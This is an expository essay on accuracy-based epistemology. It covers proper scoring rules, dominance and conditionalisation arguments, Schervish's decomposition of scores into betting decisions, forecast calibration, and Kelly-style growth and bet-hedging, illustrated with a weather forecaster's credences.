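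Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that an incoherent person's credences are faulty. She needs her evidence to work out which credences to adopt instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example by Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has a credence of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Under the Brier score, the coherent credences that dominate hers all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57, so adopting any of them would mean ignoring the known chance. The obvious repair is 0.7 and 0.3, which match the known chances, but these credences don't dominate hers. If the coin lands tails, their penalty is 0.98 and hers is 0.65.

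### Planning how to learn

The forecaster, whose credence in rain is 0.7, has a barometer in the hall. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it is falling, in which case rain is 90% likely, and a 40% chance that it is steady, in which case rain is 40% likely. Conditionalising on evidence E means adopting, for each proposition X, the credence c(X and E)/c(E), where c gives the agent's credences before learning E. If the forecaster plans to conditionalise on the reading, she will move her credence in rain to 0.9 if the barometer is falling and to 0.4 if it is steady. The table compares that plan with three others.

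| Plan | Credence if falling | Credence if steady | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalise | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.150 |
| Move half as far | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.165 |
| Ignore the barometer | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.210 |
| Jump to certainty | 1 | 0 | 0.220 |

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved in 2006 that conditionalising comes out best for every strictly proper rule. Let R(E) be the credences she plans to adopt on learning E, and let w range over the possible states of the world. The expected score of her plan is

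Σ c(E) × [Σ c(w | E) S(R(E), w)],

where the outer sum runs over the possible pieces of evidence and the inner one over the states compatible with each. The inner sum is the score that a person with the probabilities c(w | E) would expect from the credences R(E). Strict propriety makes it highest when R(E) is c(· | E) and lower for anything else. She therefore gets the highest total by conditionalising on each piece of evidence.

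Greaves and Wallace built on an earlier argument by Peter Brown about practical choices. *Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) sets out Brown's version, in which an agent chooses what to do after each piece of evidence. Conditionalising always does at least as well as any other method of updating, but another method may do equally well because different credences can lead to the same act. Under a strictly proper score, such ties can't occur because any difference in credence lowers expected accuracy.

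The theorem concerns plans she makes before reaching the hall, so she might still wonder why she should carry them out. Leitgeb and Pettigrew suggest that, once she has seen the barometer, she should use her old credences to evaluate possible new ones, counting only the states her evidence leaves open. The best new credences by this test are again her old ones conditional on that evidence.

In *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2020), Ray Briggs and Richard Pettigrew argue for conditionalising without using expected accuracy. They add the accuracy of a person's present credences to that of the credences she plans to have. Suppose the forecaster plans to move from 0.7 to 0.9 by morning, whatever the barometer does. If it rains, her two Brier penalties for rain total 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and if it stays dry they total 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.30. Holding 0.8 at both times would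 reduce the totals to 0.08 and 1.28, so she would be more accurate overall in either case. Briggs and Pettigrew show that for any present credences combined with a plan that departs from conditionalising, some other combination of credences and plan is more accurate overall, whatever happens.

These arguments for conditionalising assume that she will become certain of a true proposition from a list she can set out in advance. Evidence often doesn't meet these conditions. She may glimpse the barometer in poor light and become only fairly confident that it is falling. Richard Jeffrey proposed a standard rule for such cases, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Pettigrew that, with any additive strictly proper scoring rule, maximising expected accuracy under the constraint the glimpse imposes doesn't yield Jeffrey's rule.

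### Evidence that costs nothing

The forecaster can also use the table to decide whether to look at the barometer at all. If she goes to the hall, she can still ignore the barometer, which has the same expected penalty as never going, 0.21. Since conditionalising is the best plan, looking can't be worse in expectation than not looking. Looking is strictly better if there is any chance that what she sees will change her credence. Here it lowers her expected penalty by 0.06 and raises her expected log score from −0.611 to −0.464.

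An unlucky reading can still mislead her, as the doctor's test could. She gives a probability of 0.22 to the two unlucky cases, a falling barometer on a dry day and a steady one on a wet day. The result also assumes that she interprets the barometer properly. She would do better not to look if she were going to treat the reading as conclusive.

I. J. Good published a theorem of this kind for practical choices in 1967, and Wayne Myrvold later gave the version for accuracy. Evidence can be worth having for accuracy even when it has no practical value. The forecaster takes an umbrella whenever her credence in rain is above about 0.22, so she takes one whether her credence is 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9. The barometer can't change what she does, so it has no practical value for her that morning, but it should make her more accurate.

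The result also depends on a neutral attitude to risk. Her worst possible penalty is 0.49 if she stays out of the hall and 0.81 if she looks. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow show that someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may be right to decline free evidence, even if she cares only about accuracy. They also find that such a person may do best with a plan other than conditionalising. An accuracy-first philosopher therefore needs expected-utility reasoning as well as a measure of accuracy.

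### Does caring about truth require a proper rule?

All three results depend on strict propriety and can fail without it. Suppose the penalty for a single proposition is the fourth power of the error, rather than the square as in the Brier score. A person with a credence of 0.5 is then certain to have a penalty of 0.0625. If conditionalising on a free hint would move her credence to either 0.4 or 0.6, her expected penalty would rise to 0.0672, so she should refuse the hint.

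Norton makes a similar change to the argument from dominance by varying the power n to which errors are raised. With two outcomes, undominated credences still sum to 1 for any power above 1. With three outcomes, someone who gives each the same credence x has a penalty of (1 − x)ⁿ + 2xⁿ whichever occurs. This penalty is lowest at x = 1/3 when n is 2, at about 0.335 when n is 2.01, and at about 0.332 when n is 1.99. In the last two cases, the three credences sum to roughly 1.005 and 0.995. Norton concludes that the proof depends almost entirely on the choice of scoring rule and very little on the idea of accuracy.

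Raising the exponent from 2 to 2.01 is less damaging than it sounds, because the credences with the lowest penalty are still almost coherent. Larger exponents are a more serious problem. With cubes, three credences of 0.414 have a penalty of 0.343 whichever outcome occurs, while three credences of a third have a penalty of 0.370. In Norton's example with 28 outcomes and a fourth power, the best credence to assign equally to every outcome is one quarter, so the credences sum to 7 instead of 1. Nothing in the idea of closeness to the truth alone seems to forbid cubes or fourth powers.

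A person can keep a cubic penalty for confidence in a falsehood and still have a strictly proper rule, but Norton's general formula then requires her penalty for doubting a truth to be ½ − (3/2)x² + x³, up to an added constant, where x is her credence. She would be unlikely to choose this function if she were only asking how far x is from 1.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, make this point against accuracy-first philosophers with an analogy to exam scoring. A teacher who gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank encourages guessing, while one who deducts marks for wrong answers discourages it. Both teachers reward accuracy. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard propose scoring credences similarly, with a "liberal" penalty that raises the error to the power 3/2 and a "conservative" one that cubes it. Both penalties always fall as a credence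 moves towards the truth. But someone who knows that an event has a 0.7 chance minimises her expected liberal penalty with a credence of about 0.84 and her expected conservative penalty with one of about 0.60.

One could object that examiners use marks to find out what students know, whereas the philosophers want to know what accuracy is. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that everyone can agree that a credence of 0.8 in a truth is more accurate than one of 0.7 and still disagree about how much more to reward it. This seems right as far as it goes, because an ordering of single credences doesn't fix the sizes of the gaps between them, and those gaps determine which credence has the best expected score.

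Ben Levinstein raises another difficulty, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. How much a truth matters to someone can depend on how things turn out. Truths about a person's welfare, for example, become important to her if she falls in love with that person, but not if they never meet. Weighting accuracy by this kind of importance can make a proper scoring rule improper. Suppose a householder has a credence of 0.1 that there will be a flood, and accuracy about it would matter nine times as much if the flood came. Under the weighted Brier score, her expected penalty for a credence x is 0.9(1 − x)² + 0.9x², which is lowest at x = 0.5 rather than at her actual credence of 0.1. One can reply that such importance is practical rather than epistemic, but that reply requires an account of which kinds of caring about the truth count as epistemic.

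### A credence that favours its own replacement

The usual defence of propriety starts from a remark by David Lewis about methods of reasoning. If you trust a method, and it rates another method as more accurate, you should switch to that one. Suppose someone with a credence of 0.7 measures accuracy by the conservative penalty. She expects a penalty of about 0.122 from her own credence and about 0.110 from a credence of 0.60. If she adopts 0.60 and repeats the calculation, she will prefer 0.55, and if she continues, her credence will move towards 0.5 without her having learned anything. Philosophers call credences like her original one modest, because their holder expects other credences to be more accurate.

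Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, argue that this is a weaker case against improper rules than it seems. A person has a problem only if she combines a modest credence with the measure that makes it modest, and she can solve it by changing either. Under the conservative penalty, for example, neither a credence of exactly one half nor certainty is modest. The argument also doesn't support strict propriety, because a person who thinks another credence is only as good as hers has no reason to give up her own.

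Joyce (2009) tries to close the gap by appealing to objective chances. He argues that for any coherent credences, someone could learn that they match the chances, and it would then clearly be rational to hold them. A measure that made them modest would wrongly count them as irrational, so every acceptable measure must be proper. Blackwell and Drucker reply that some coherent credences could never be rational in this way. For instance, nobody could rationally be certain that there are currently no states of mind, even if the chance of that were 1. And since the chance of any past event is now 0 or 1, no one can learn that the chance of Lincoln's assassination is 0.4.

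These counterexamples defeat the claim about *every* coherent credence, but Joyce can still argue from a single ordinary case. If a die is fair, a credence of one sixth in each face is surely reasonable. Of all the power penalties with exponents above 1, only the Brier score makes those credences immodest. The case therefore excludes the liberal and conservative penalties, though it doesn't show that every acceptable measure is strictly proper.

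It is less clear what a concern for truth contributes to this defence. The die example relies on the norm that credences should match known chances. Pettigrew's accuracy argument for that norm assumes a strictly proper measure, so it would be circular for him to use the norm to justify propriety. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard add that Joyce treats self-trust as valuable in itself, which makes it a second value alongside accuracy.

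Pettigrew instead appeals to calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer with an example of two gardeners, Bonnie and Clyde, who know that exactly one of their two toadstools is edible. Bonnie gives each a credence of 0.5. Clyde gives the edible one 0.9 and the other 0.2. Bonnie is perfectly calibrated, but Clyde is far more accurate: his Brier penalty is 0.05 and hers is 0.50. Rewarding calibration for its own sake therefore means rewarding something other than accuracy.

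Norton objects that these defences give coherent credences special protection, and asks why a measure of accuracy may count against incoherent credences but never against coherent ones. If the person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain weights the possible Brier penalties by her own credences, she finds that 0.5 and 0.5 do better. She too seems to favour replacing her credences. But her weights sum to 1.2, so the result is not strictly an expectation, and it is unclear what the test would mean for her.

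The defence works for someone who already accepts that coherent credences are often the right response to evidence, since she can reasonably demand a measure that doesn't give her a reason to abandon them. But the defence doesn't show that someone who starts with only a concern for truth must accept a strictly proper rule. Some philosophers look for the missing support in the practical decisions that credences guide.

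### Whether accuracy is a single number

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, question whether accuracy can be measured numerically. In ordinary decision theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides a numerical measure of utility, but only for an agent who can compare any two options. Decision theorists often justify that assumption by appealing to what she would choose if offered both. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler see no similar justification for accuracy, because accuracy is supposed to be independent of anyone's preferences.

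Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler imagine that Alison has a credence of 0.4 in a truth of mechanics and 0.6 in a truth of genetics, while Bill's credences are the other way round. Neither seems more accurate overall. But if they were equally accurate, then Carole, with credences of 0.4 and 0.61, would have to be more accurate than Bill, because she is more accurate than Alison. Many people would hesitate to say so, because Bill is still more accurate about mechanics. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler conclude that Alison and Bill are incomparable, and that any formula that ranks them depends on a judgment about the relative importance of mechanics and genetics.

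The objection applies even to the simplest case of dominance. When the person with two credences of 0.6 moves to 0.5 and 0.5 and it rains, her penalty for "rain" rises by 0.09. Her total penalty falls only because her penalty for "no rain" falls by 0.11. If accuracy about rain counted double, the change would leave her worse off when it rained. She could still do better than her original credences whether or not it rained, for example with 0.53 for "rain" and 0.47 for "no rain".

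So for any fixed positive weights, some coherent credences dominate hers, but no single alternative does so under all such weights. Aaron Bronfman pointed out that a person in this position might reasonably keep her credences, since any change would be a loss by some acceptable measure. A defender can answer that "rain" and "no rain" are answers to the same question and deserve equal weight. That is plausible here, but it offers little help in weighting claims about mechanics against claims about genetics.

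### Beliefs and outcomes

If we accept the accuracy measure and its propriety, the result about free evidence comes closest to giving a reason for action. Accuracy gives the forecaster some reason to walk to the hall, but she still has to weigh it against practical reasons, such as avoiding a cold corridor. No scoring rule determines how much her Brier penalty would have to fall to outweigh them.

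Otherwise the theorems compare only states of belief and ways of revising them. They take as given the possible states of the world and, where they use expected accuracy, the person's credences in those states. They also assume that believing something doesn't affect whether it is true. None of the three results bears on whether a farmer who needs rain should irrigate, whether a couple planning an outdoor wedding should hire a tent, or which of them should get the weather they want.

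## Accuracy as an average over practical decisions

Someone who uses her credences to make decisions has a reason to score them with a strictly proper rule, whether or not she cares about truth for its own sake. The reason comes from a theorem that Schervish proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). For a single proposition, every proper scoring rule is in effect an average of the losses a credence would cause over a range of simple choices between two acts.

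### A ticket that pays if it rains

A ticket costs t, where t is between 0 and 1, and pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. Someone with a credence of x in rain expects the ticket to pay x, so she buys it when x is greater than t. Her avoidable loss is the difference between what the better choice would have given her, in the weather that occurred, and what she ended up with. If she declines the ticket and it rains, her avoidable loss is 1 − t. If she buys it and the day is dry, it is t. In the other two cases she made the better choice, so it is 0.

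With her credence of 0.7, the forecaster turns down a ticket priced at 0.8 and misses a gain of 0.2 if it rains. She buys one priced at 0.1 and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A single ticket is a crude test of a credence, because it matters only which side of the price the credence falls on. But she usually forms her credence before she knows what she will use it for, so she has to consider many possible prices. Let w(t) be the weight of the price t, which is the probability density of meeting that price multiplied by the number of tickets she expects to be at stake there. If it rains, she will regret declining the tickets that cost more than x. If it stays dry, she will regret buying the ones that cost less. Her average avoidable loss is therefore

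∫ₓ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt if it rains,

∫₀ˣ t w(t) dt if it stays dry.

If every price has a weight of 1, the two integrals are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2, which are half the Brier penalties. For the forecaster, they are 0.045 and 0.245.

Now suppose the weight is 1/(t(1 − t)), which is larger for prices near 0 and 1. The two integrals then give the log penalties. In the first, 1 − t cancels, leaving the integral of 1/t from x to 1, which is −log x. In the second, t cancels, leaving −log(1 − x).

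The tickets also show why such a rule is proper. Suppose the forecaster believes 0.7 but acts as if she believed 0.9. At prices below 0.7 she buys either way, and at prices above 0.9 she declines either way. At the prices in between, she buys tickets that she herself thinks are overpriced. One priced at 0.8, for example, costs her 0.1 in expectation. With equal weights, these overpayments average 0.02 over the whole range of prices, which is half the expected Brier loss from reporting 0.9 instead of 0.7. In general, the expected loss from acting on x when she believes p is

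∫ₓᵖ (p − t) w(t) dt.

This is never negative, and it is positive if any of the prices between x and p have weight. If every interval of prices has some weight, the rule is strictly proper. If she is certain to face only the prices 0.1 and 0.5, the rule is proper but not strictly so, since credences of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same purchases.

### Recovering the weights from a rule

Schervish's theorem also lets us recover the weights from a proper rule. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* gives a short proof for smooth rules. Let A(t) be the rate at which the penalty falls as a credence rises past t when the proposition is true, and B(t) the rate at which it grows when the proposition is false. If someone with credence t minimises her expected penalty by reporting t, the expected gain and loss from a tiny increase in her report must balance, so tA(t) = (1 − t)B(t). Therefore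 A(t)/(1 − t) equals B(t)/t, and this common value is the weight w(t). For the Brier penalty, A(t) is 2(1 − t) and B(t) is 2t, so the weight is 2 at every price. If a rule's penalty jumps at some price, the rule has concentrated weight at that price.

An improper rule fails this test. Under the cubic penalty that Daoust and Côté-Bouchard call conservative, the two ratios are 3(1 − t) and 3t. At a price of 0.2 they are 2.4 and 0.6, so a mistake about that ticket would have to count four times as heavily if it rained as if it stayed dry. But someone whose stakes depended on the weather like this would consider that when deciding whether to buy, and would no longer break even at a credence of 0.2. No collection of ticket decisions matches the cubic penalty or absolute distance.

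The weight at each price equals the second derivative of the convex function that generates the rule. The table gives this weight for the three most common rules.

| Price of the ticket | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2.83 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 11.1 | 1.35 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 101 | 1.03 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 1,001 | 1.00 |

In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, the philosopher Ben Levinstein (2017) uses these weights to match scoring rules to people's circumstances. In his examples, most decisions about rain, such as whether to cancel a picnic, depend on whether rain is more likely than not, so the spherical score fits reasonably well. For a householder, a 1 in 100 chance that her house will burn down may justify an expensive insurance policy that a 1 in 10,000 chance wouldn't, so something like the log score is appropriate over that range. But she will probably do the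 same things whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million, and the log score gives that difference as much weight as any other factor of ten.

The log score thus suits, at best approximately, an agent who expects many decisions at extreme odds, or very large stakes when such decisions arise. Its weights add up to infinity, because prices between 0.001 and 0.01 carry about as much total weight as prices between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on for each further factor of ten. If the agent's stakes are limited, her total weight must be finite. Her weighting then has to fall below the log weighting somewhere near 0 or 1, and her penalty for being certain of a falsehood is finite too. An argument from ordinary decisions to exactly the log score therefore needs unlimited stakes, unless it relies on something else, such as the growth of wealth under repeated betting.

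### From any decision to a scoring rule

Other decisions can be put in the same form as buying tickets on rain. If it rains, having an umbrella is worth 7 to the forecaster and going without is worth 0, so her avoidable loss from leaving it at home is 7. If it stays dry, carrying it is worth 8 and leaving it at home is worth 10, so her avoidable loss from carrying it is 2. A decision about whether to buy nine tickets at 2/9 each has the same losses. If it rains, she misses 9 × 7/9 = 7 by declining them, and if it doesn't, she loses 9 × 2/9 = 2 by buying them. The number of tickets measures the stakes, and the price, about 0.22, is the credence in rain above which she takes the umbrella.

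A decision with more options is equivalent to a bundle of tickets at different prices. Suppose the forecaster also owns a raincoat, and wearing it is worth 4 in the rain and 9.5 on a dry day. She will take neither if her credence is below 1/9, wear the coat if it is between 1/9 and 1/3, and carry the umbrella if it is higher. This is equivalent to deciding whether to buy 4.5 tickets at 1/9 each and another 4.5 at 1/3 each. If she takes neither and it rains, her avoidable losses on the two batches are 4 and 3, which add up to the 7 she would have gained by taking the umbrella.

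Decisions about an event with more than two outcomes don't break down into tickets as neatly, but they still give rise to proper rules. Foster and Hart (2026) state the general result in *Proper Calibeating* and credit it to Savage (1971). A scoring rule is proper if and only if some decision problem induces it. A decision problem induces a rule that scores each set of probabilities by the utility of the act that someone who held them would choose. A person can't expect to do better by acting on probabilities other than her own, because she used her own to find the best act. Conversely, any proper rule gives a decision problem in which the available acts are the possible reports and the utility is the score. This second half is hardly surprising, since being scored is itself a practical problem, as it was for the miser in de Finetti and Savage's game. Schervish's theorem is more informative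 because it breaks the score down into decisions that people might face even if nobody were scoring them.

### Forecasts for people with unknown plans

A weather service doesn't know what its listeners will do with its forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that doing well by one proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, doesn't guarantee that everyone who relies on the forecasts will benefit.

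In their example, half of the events occur and half don't. Suppose the events are 100 days of weather, 50 of them wet, and a forecaster announces either certain rain or certain sunshine each day. She is right on 40 of the wet days and 40 of the dry ones. Her average Brier penalty is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 she would get by always announcing the overall frequency of 50%. A listener has to bet for or against rain each day at odds of nine to one. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. If he acts on a constant 50%, he bets on rain every day and makes 40, but if he follows the forecaster, he makes only 30.

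The table illustrates the problem using Schervish's tickets. It shows the average avoidable loss per day for someone deciding whether to buy a single ticket. It also includes a third forecaster, who announces 80% and 20% on the days when the first announces certainty.

| Price of the ticket | Announces 100% or 0% | Always announces 50% | Announces 80% or 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
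| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average over all prices | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.08 |

The bottom row is half the Brier penalty in each case. The overconfident forecaster beats the constant 50% on average because she is much more useful at intermediate prices. She is worse than useless to anyone who faces prices below 0.2 or above 0.8, which an average can't show.

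Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, for every bounded proper rule, a forecaster can score as well as the constant forecast under that rule and still score much worse than it under another. The log score is unbounded, so their theorem doesn't cover it, but it has the same problem. If the overconfident forecaster announced 95% and 5% instead of certainties, her average log score would be about −0.64, which beats the constant forecast's −0.69. The listener betting at nine to one would place the same bets as before and still make 30 instead of 40.

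Calibration does protect him. The third forecaster sorts the days exactly as the first does, but it rains on 80% of the days when she announces 80% and on 20% of the days when she announces 20%. A listener who takes a calibrated forecast at face value chooses the best response to the frequencies behind each announcement, whatever his preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues measure miscalibration by comparing the number of wet days that each announced probability implied with the number that occurred, and adding up the differences. If a listener's utilities lie between −1 and 1, his total regret, which is what he loses by following the forecasts instead of the overall frequency, is at most four times this error.

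He doesn't need perfect calibration, however. If a forecaster who always announced 50% instead announced a different probability each day, slightly above one half on wet days and slightly below on dry ones, every forecast would be closer to the truth than before. Yet her measured calibration error would be about half the number of days. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, U-calibration, which is the largest regret that a sequence of forecasts produces under any bounded proper rule. For yes-or-no events, this is at most twice the regret under the worst rule based on a single ticket price. They also give a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error over T days grows only in proportion to √T, whatever the weather, so the regret per day shrinks towards zero. No method can guarantee such slow growth for calibration error.

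With more than two outcomes, a forecaster can be well calibrated about each outcome separately and still leave some people who act on the forecasts with large regrets. With four or more outcomes, no family of simple rules with a fixed number of parameters can do what single ticket prices do for rain.

Foster and Hart consider a more demanding kind of regret, in which the listener asks in hindsight how he could best have responded to each announcement. They show that this regret equals the forecaster's calibration error, measured by the scoring rule that the listener's decision problem induces. A forecasting method is therefore calibrated if and only if everyone with bounded utilities can rely on it without regret in the long run.

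Foster and Hart find that no such guarantee exists for comparisons of skill. A forecaster "calibeats" a rival if she scores at least as well as the rival would have with corrected calibration. In their example, one perfectly calibrated forecaster calibeats another under the Brier score but not under the spherical score. A listener can take both forecasters' announcements at face value, but the two sort the days differently, and which sorting is more useful depends on the decision. Foster and Hart therefore propose that a forecaster should match the standard of someone who could see both sets of announcements. If she does, no listener with bounded utilities gains anything in the long run by also consulting the rival.

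### The pragmatist account

Levinstein uses Schervish's theorem to explain why accuracy is valuable. He supposes that all value is ultimately practical and that credences are valuable because they help people get what they want. A person can then work out the value of a credence before she knows which decisions it will guide, by averaging over the decisions she might face. This gives her a measure of accuracy that doesn't refer to any particular decision, though it reflects her expectations about all of them. If she rules out no price, however unlikely she is to meet it, her measure will be strictly proper.

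Allan Gibbard had reached a related conclusion in 2007. He argued that someone should stand by her own credences because she expects no others to guide her actions better, and that a pure concern for truth doesn't explain why she should.

On this view, the right scoring rule depends on the decisions a person will face, and she may need different rules for different propositions. She is far more likely to act on a belief about rain than on one about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, so her overall score should give rain much more weight.

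The account also gives an agent a way to compare accuracy with other goods. Levinstein describes a baseball fan, Alice, whose credence that her team will win is 0.5. She can look up who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability, or she can use a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result and otherwise gives her no information. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.1875 if she looks up the pitcher and 0.2 if she uses the other source. Her expected log penalties are about 0.56 and 0.55, so the log score favours the other source.

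This is because the ticket price determines which source is more useful. If a ticket on Alice's team costs 0.1, the pitcher's name is useless to her, since she will buy the ticket whether her credence is 0.25 or 0.75. She might learn from the other source that her team lost, which would save her the price. If the ticket costs 0.5, the pitcher's name is more useful, because she can always use it to decide which way to bet.

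If Alice cares about money and expects to be offered a bet that pays $2, at a price drawn uniformly between $0 and $2, then her Brier penalty is her expected loss in dollars. Before she looks anything up, the penalty is $0.25, so she should pay up to 6.25 cents for the pitcher's name and 5 cents for the other source. Similarly, if the forecaster's score comes from her practical utilities, she can weigh the expected benefit of reading her barometer against the discomfort of a cold corridor.

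A poll of 5,000 voters is worth more than a poll of 50 under every strictly proper scoring rule, provided that both pollsters choose their samples sensibly. Someone who doesn't know which decisions they will face can therefore still rank some sources of information.

Levinstein's pragmatist account assumes that the agent's credences obey the laws of probability. He justifies this with Dutch books, sets of bets that an incoherent person would accept even though together they guarantee her a loss. Because the account relies on this practical argument for coherence before it introduces scoring rules, it can't also serve as an independent accuracy argument for coherence. Levinstein also assumes that neither the agent's acts nor her credences affect whether the proposition is true. A credence that she will be promoted is different from a credence that she will be promoted if she bribes her boss,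 and only the first can be evaluated with tickets.

### Whether practical value comes first

An accuracy-first philosopher can accept Schervish's proof and still deny that it shows why accuracy is valuable. A historian might want to know whether a medieval letter is a forgery, and grade her credence by the Brier score because she thinks it measures closeness to the truth. By the theorem, her rule gives every ticket price equal weight, even though she has never thought of betting on the letter and nobody will offer her a bet. The rule has this weighting whatever her reasons for choosing it, so the weighting is no evidence that her reasons were practical.

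The pragmatist can answer that the researcher might have to act on her credence one day, and that any chance of this, however small, is enough to make her measure strictly proper. But the stakes would then be tiny, and she may spend years on the question. Her research involves practical choices, such as which archive to visit, but she makes them to find out about the letter, so they don't obviously explain why finding out is worth the trouble. A pragmatist could insist that her curiosity is just another preference. That may be right, but accuracy is then part of what she wants instead of a summary of how well her credence helps her get other things.

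Levinstein allows that proper rules may have a satisfactory defence that makes no appeal to practical considerations, and he doesn't claim to have refuted the accuracy-first view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* notes that supporters and opponents of the view that accuracy is the only epistemic good can agree that if the view is true, then credences ought to obey the laws of probability. Schervish's theorem supports another conditional, that if credences matter only as guides to action, then a coherent agent who might face any price ought to evaluate them with a strictly proper rule. Someone can accept both conditionals without deciding which view is true.

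The pragmatist still has the better explanation of strict propriety. The accuracy-first philosopher has trouble showing that a concern for truth alone rules out scores based on cubed or absolute distance, while the pragmatist can argue that no set of decisions about tickets would lead anyone to use them. This gives people who act on their beliefs a good reason to use strictly proper rules, but it is a weaker reason for the historian unless she wants her credences to suit decisions she doesn't expect to make.

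In explaining an agent's choices, as opposed to evaluating her beliefs, practical utilities more clearly come before scoring rules. Utilities, together with expectations about future decisions, determine a scoring rule, but the scoring rule doesn't determine the utilities. Consider a gardener who values rain at 107 if she has an umbrella and 100 if she doesn't, and values a dry day at 8 with an umbrella and 10 without. Her avoidable losses are 7 in rain and 2 in dry weather, the same as the forecaster's. Both take an umbrella when their credence in rain is above 2/9, and this decision induces the same scoring rule for both. Yet the gardener would much rather it rained and the forecaster would rather it didn't. The scoring rule doesn't reflect this difference because avoidable losses compare acts only within the same weather, which is all that matters when deciding whether to take an umbrella.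 If the two women could control the weather, they would choose differently, and we couldn't predict their choices from the scoring rule they share.

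## Whether growth, competition and many goals favour accurate agents

The gardener and the forecaster want different weather, but both make better decisions with accurate credences about it. This suggests that agents that prosper and last tend to be accurate, whatever they want, which is a more modest claim than that agents maximise accuracy. How far it holds depends on what the agents compete for and how.

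### Bettors who reinvest

Suppose that every day has a 0.7 chance of rain, independently of the others. Each morning a bettor divides all her money between rain and dry weather in proportion to her credences. The odds are even, so she gets back twice what she staked on the weather that occurs and loses the rest. If her credence in that weather was q(o), she ends the day with 2q(o) times what she had in the morning. Her gains multiply from day to day, so their logarithms add, and in the long run the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of

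log 2 + Σ Q(o) log q(o)

a day. The second term is her expected log score. With a credence of 0.7 her growth rate is 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082, and with a credence of 0.9 it is −0.071. After 100 days, 70 of them wet, the accurate bettor has about 3,700 times her original stake and the overconfident one has less than a thousandth of hers. A bettor with a credence of 0.5 has exactly what she started with. Credences of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier penalty here, but only one of them leads to ruin.

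Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while he can still bet at the original odds. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire is right 70% of the time, his best growth rate is 0.082 a game with natural logarithms, or 0.119 with logarithms to base 2. The base-2 figure equals the rate, in bits per game, at which the wire transmits information.

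Kelly says the logarithm appears because the gambler reinvests his winnings, not because of how he values money. A gambler maximising expected wealth would stake everything on the more likely outcome every time. After ten rounds her expected wealth would be about 29 times her starting wealth, compared with about 4.4 times for the accurate bettor, but she would have a 97% chance of being broke. Kelly shows that a gambler who uses the growth-maximising fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He leaves open how the growth-maximising fraction compares with strategies that change over time.

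Kelly advises a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but cannot reinvest his winnings to put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return. At even odds, he would then make the same bet with a credence of 0.7 in an outcome as with 0.9, so having the more accurate credence would not earn him more.

For other odds, let r(o) be the probability at which a bet on o would be fair. If these probabilities sum to 1, so that the bookmaker takes no cut, the bettor's growth rate is

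D(Q‖r) − D(Q‖q).

She makes money in the long run only if her credences are closer to the truth than the odds are, as measured by relative entropy.

However, a bettor's growth depends on how she divides her money, and she needn't divide it according to her credences. With a credence of 0.9, Kelly's gambler would divide his money 90 to 10, which at even odds is a net bet of 80% of his wealth. An overconfident but cautious bettor with the same credence might stake only half as much. Her net bet would then be 40%, the same as the accurate bettor makes by dividing her money 70 to 30, so their wealth would grow equally fast and nobody could tell from it that the cautious bettor's credence was wrong.

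### Seeds and uncertain years

A population of plants in a variable climate faces a similar problem. In bet-hedging, genetically identical individuals develop differently. Biologists first proposed it to explain why annual plants leave some of their seeds ungerminated, as *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* recounts. *Information and fitness in two-state systems* lists experimental evidence of it in bacteria, a virus and coral.

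In the simplest case, each seed suits either wet years or dry ones and leaves no offspring in the other kind. If 70% of years are wet, a lineage grows fastest when 70% of its seeds suit wet years, for the same reason that the bettor does best with a credence of 0.7. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* shows that the best possible growth rate without a cue is lower than the rate with perfect foresight by the entropy of the environment, here 0.611 a year. A cue narrows this gap by its mutual information with the environment, which is the average amount by which it reduces the entropy. A cue as good as the forecaster's barometer would add 0.147 a year.

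*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) shows that measuring information by its effect on fitness agrees in many cases with measuring it by entropy, if fitness means long-term growth. Biologists had usually used the fitness measure, which seemed to have little to do with entropy.

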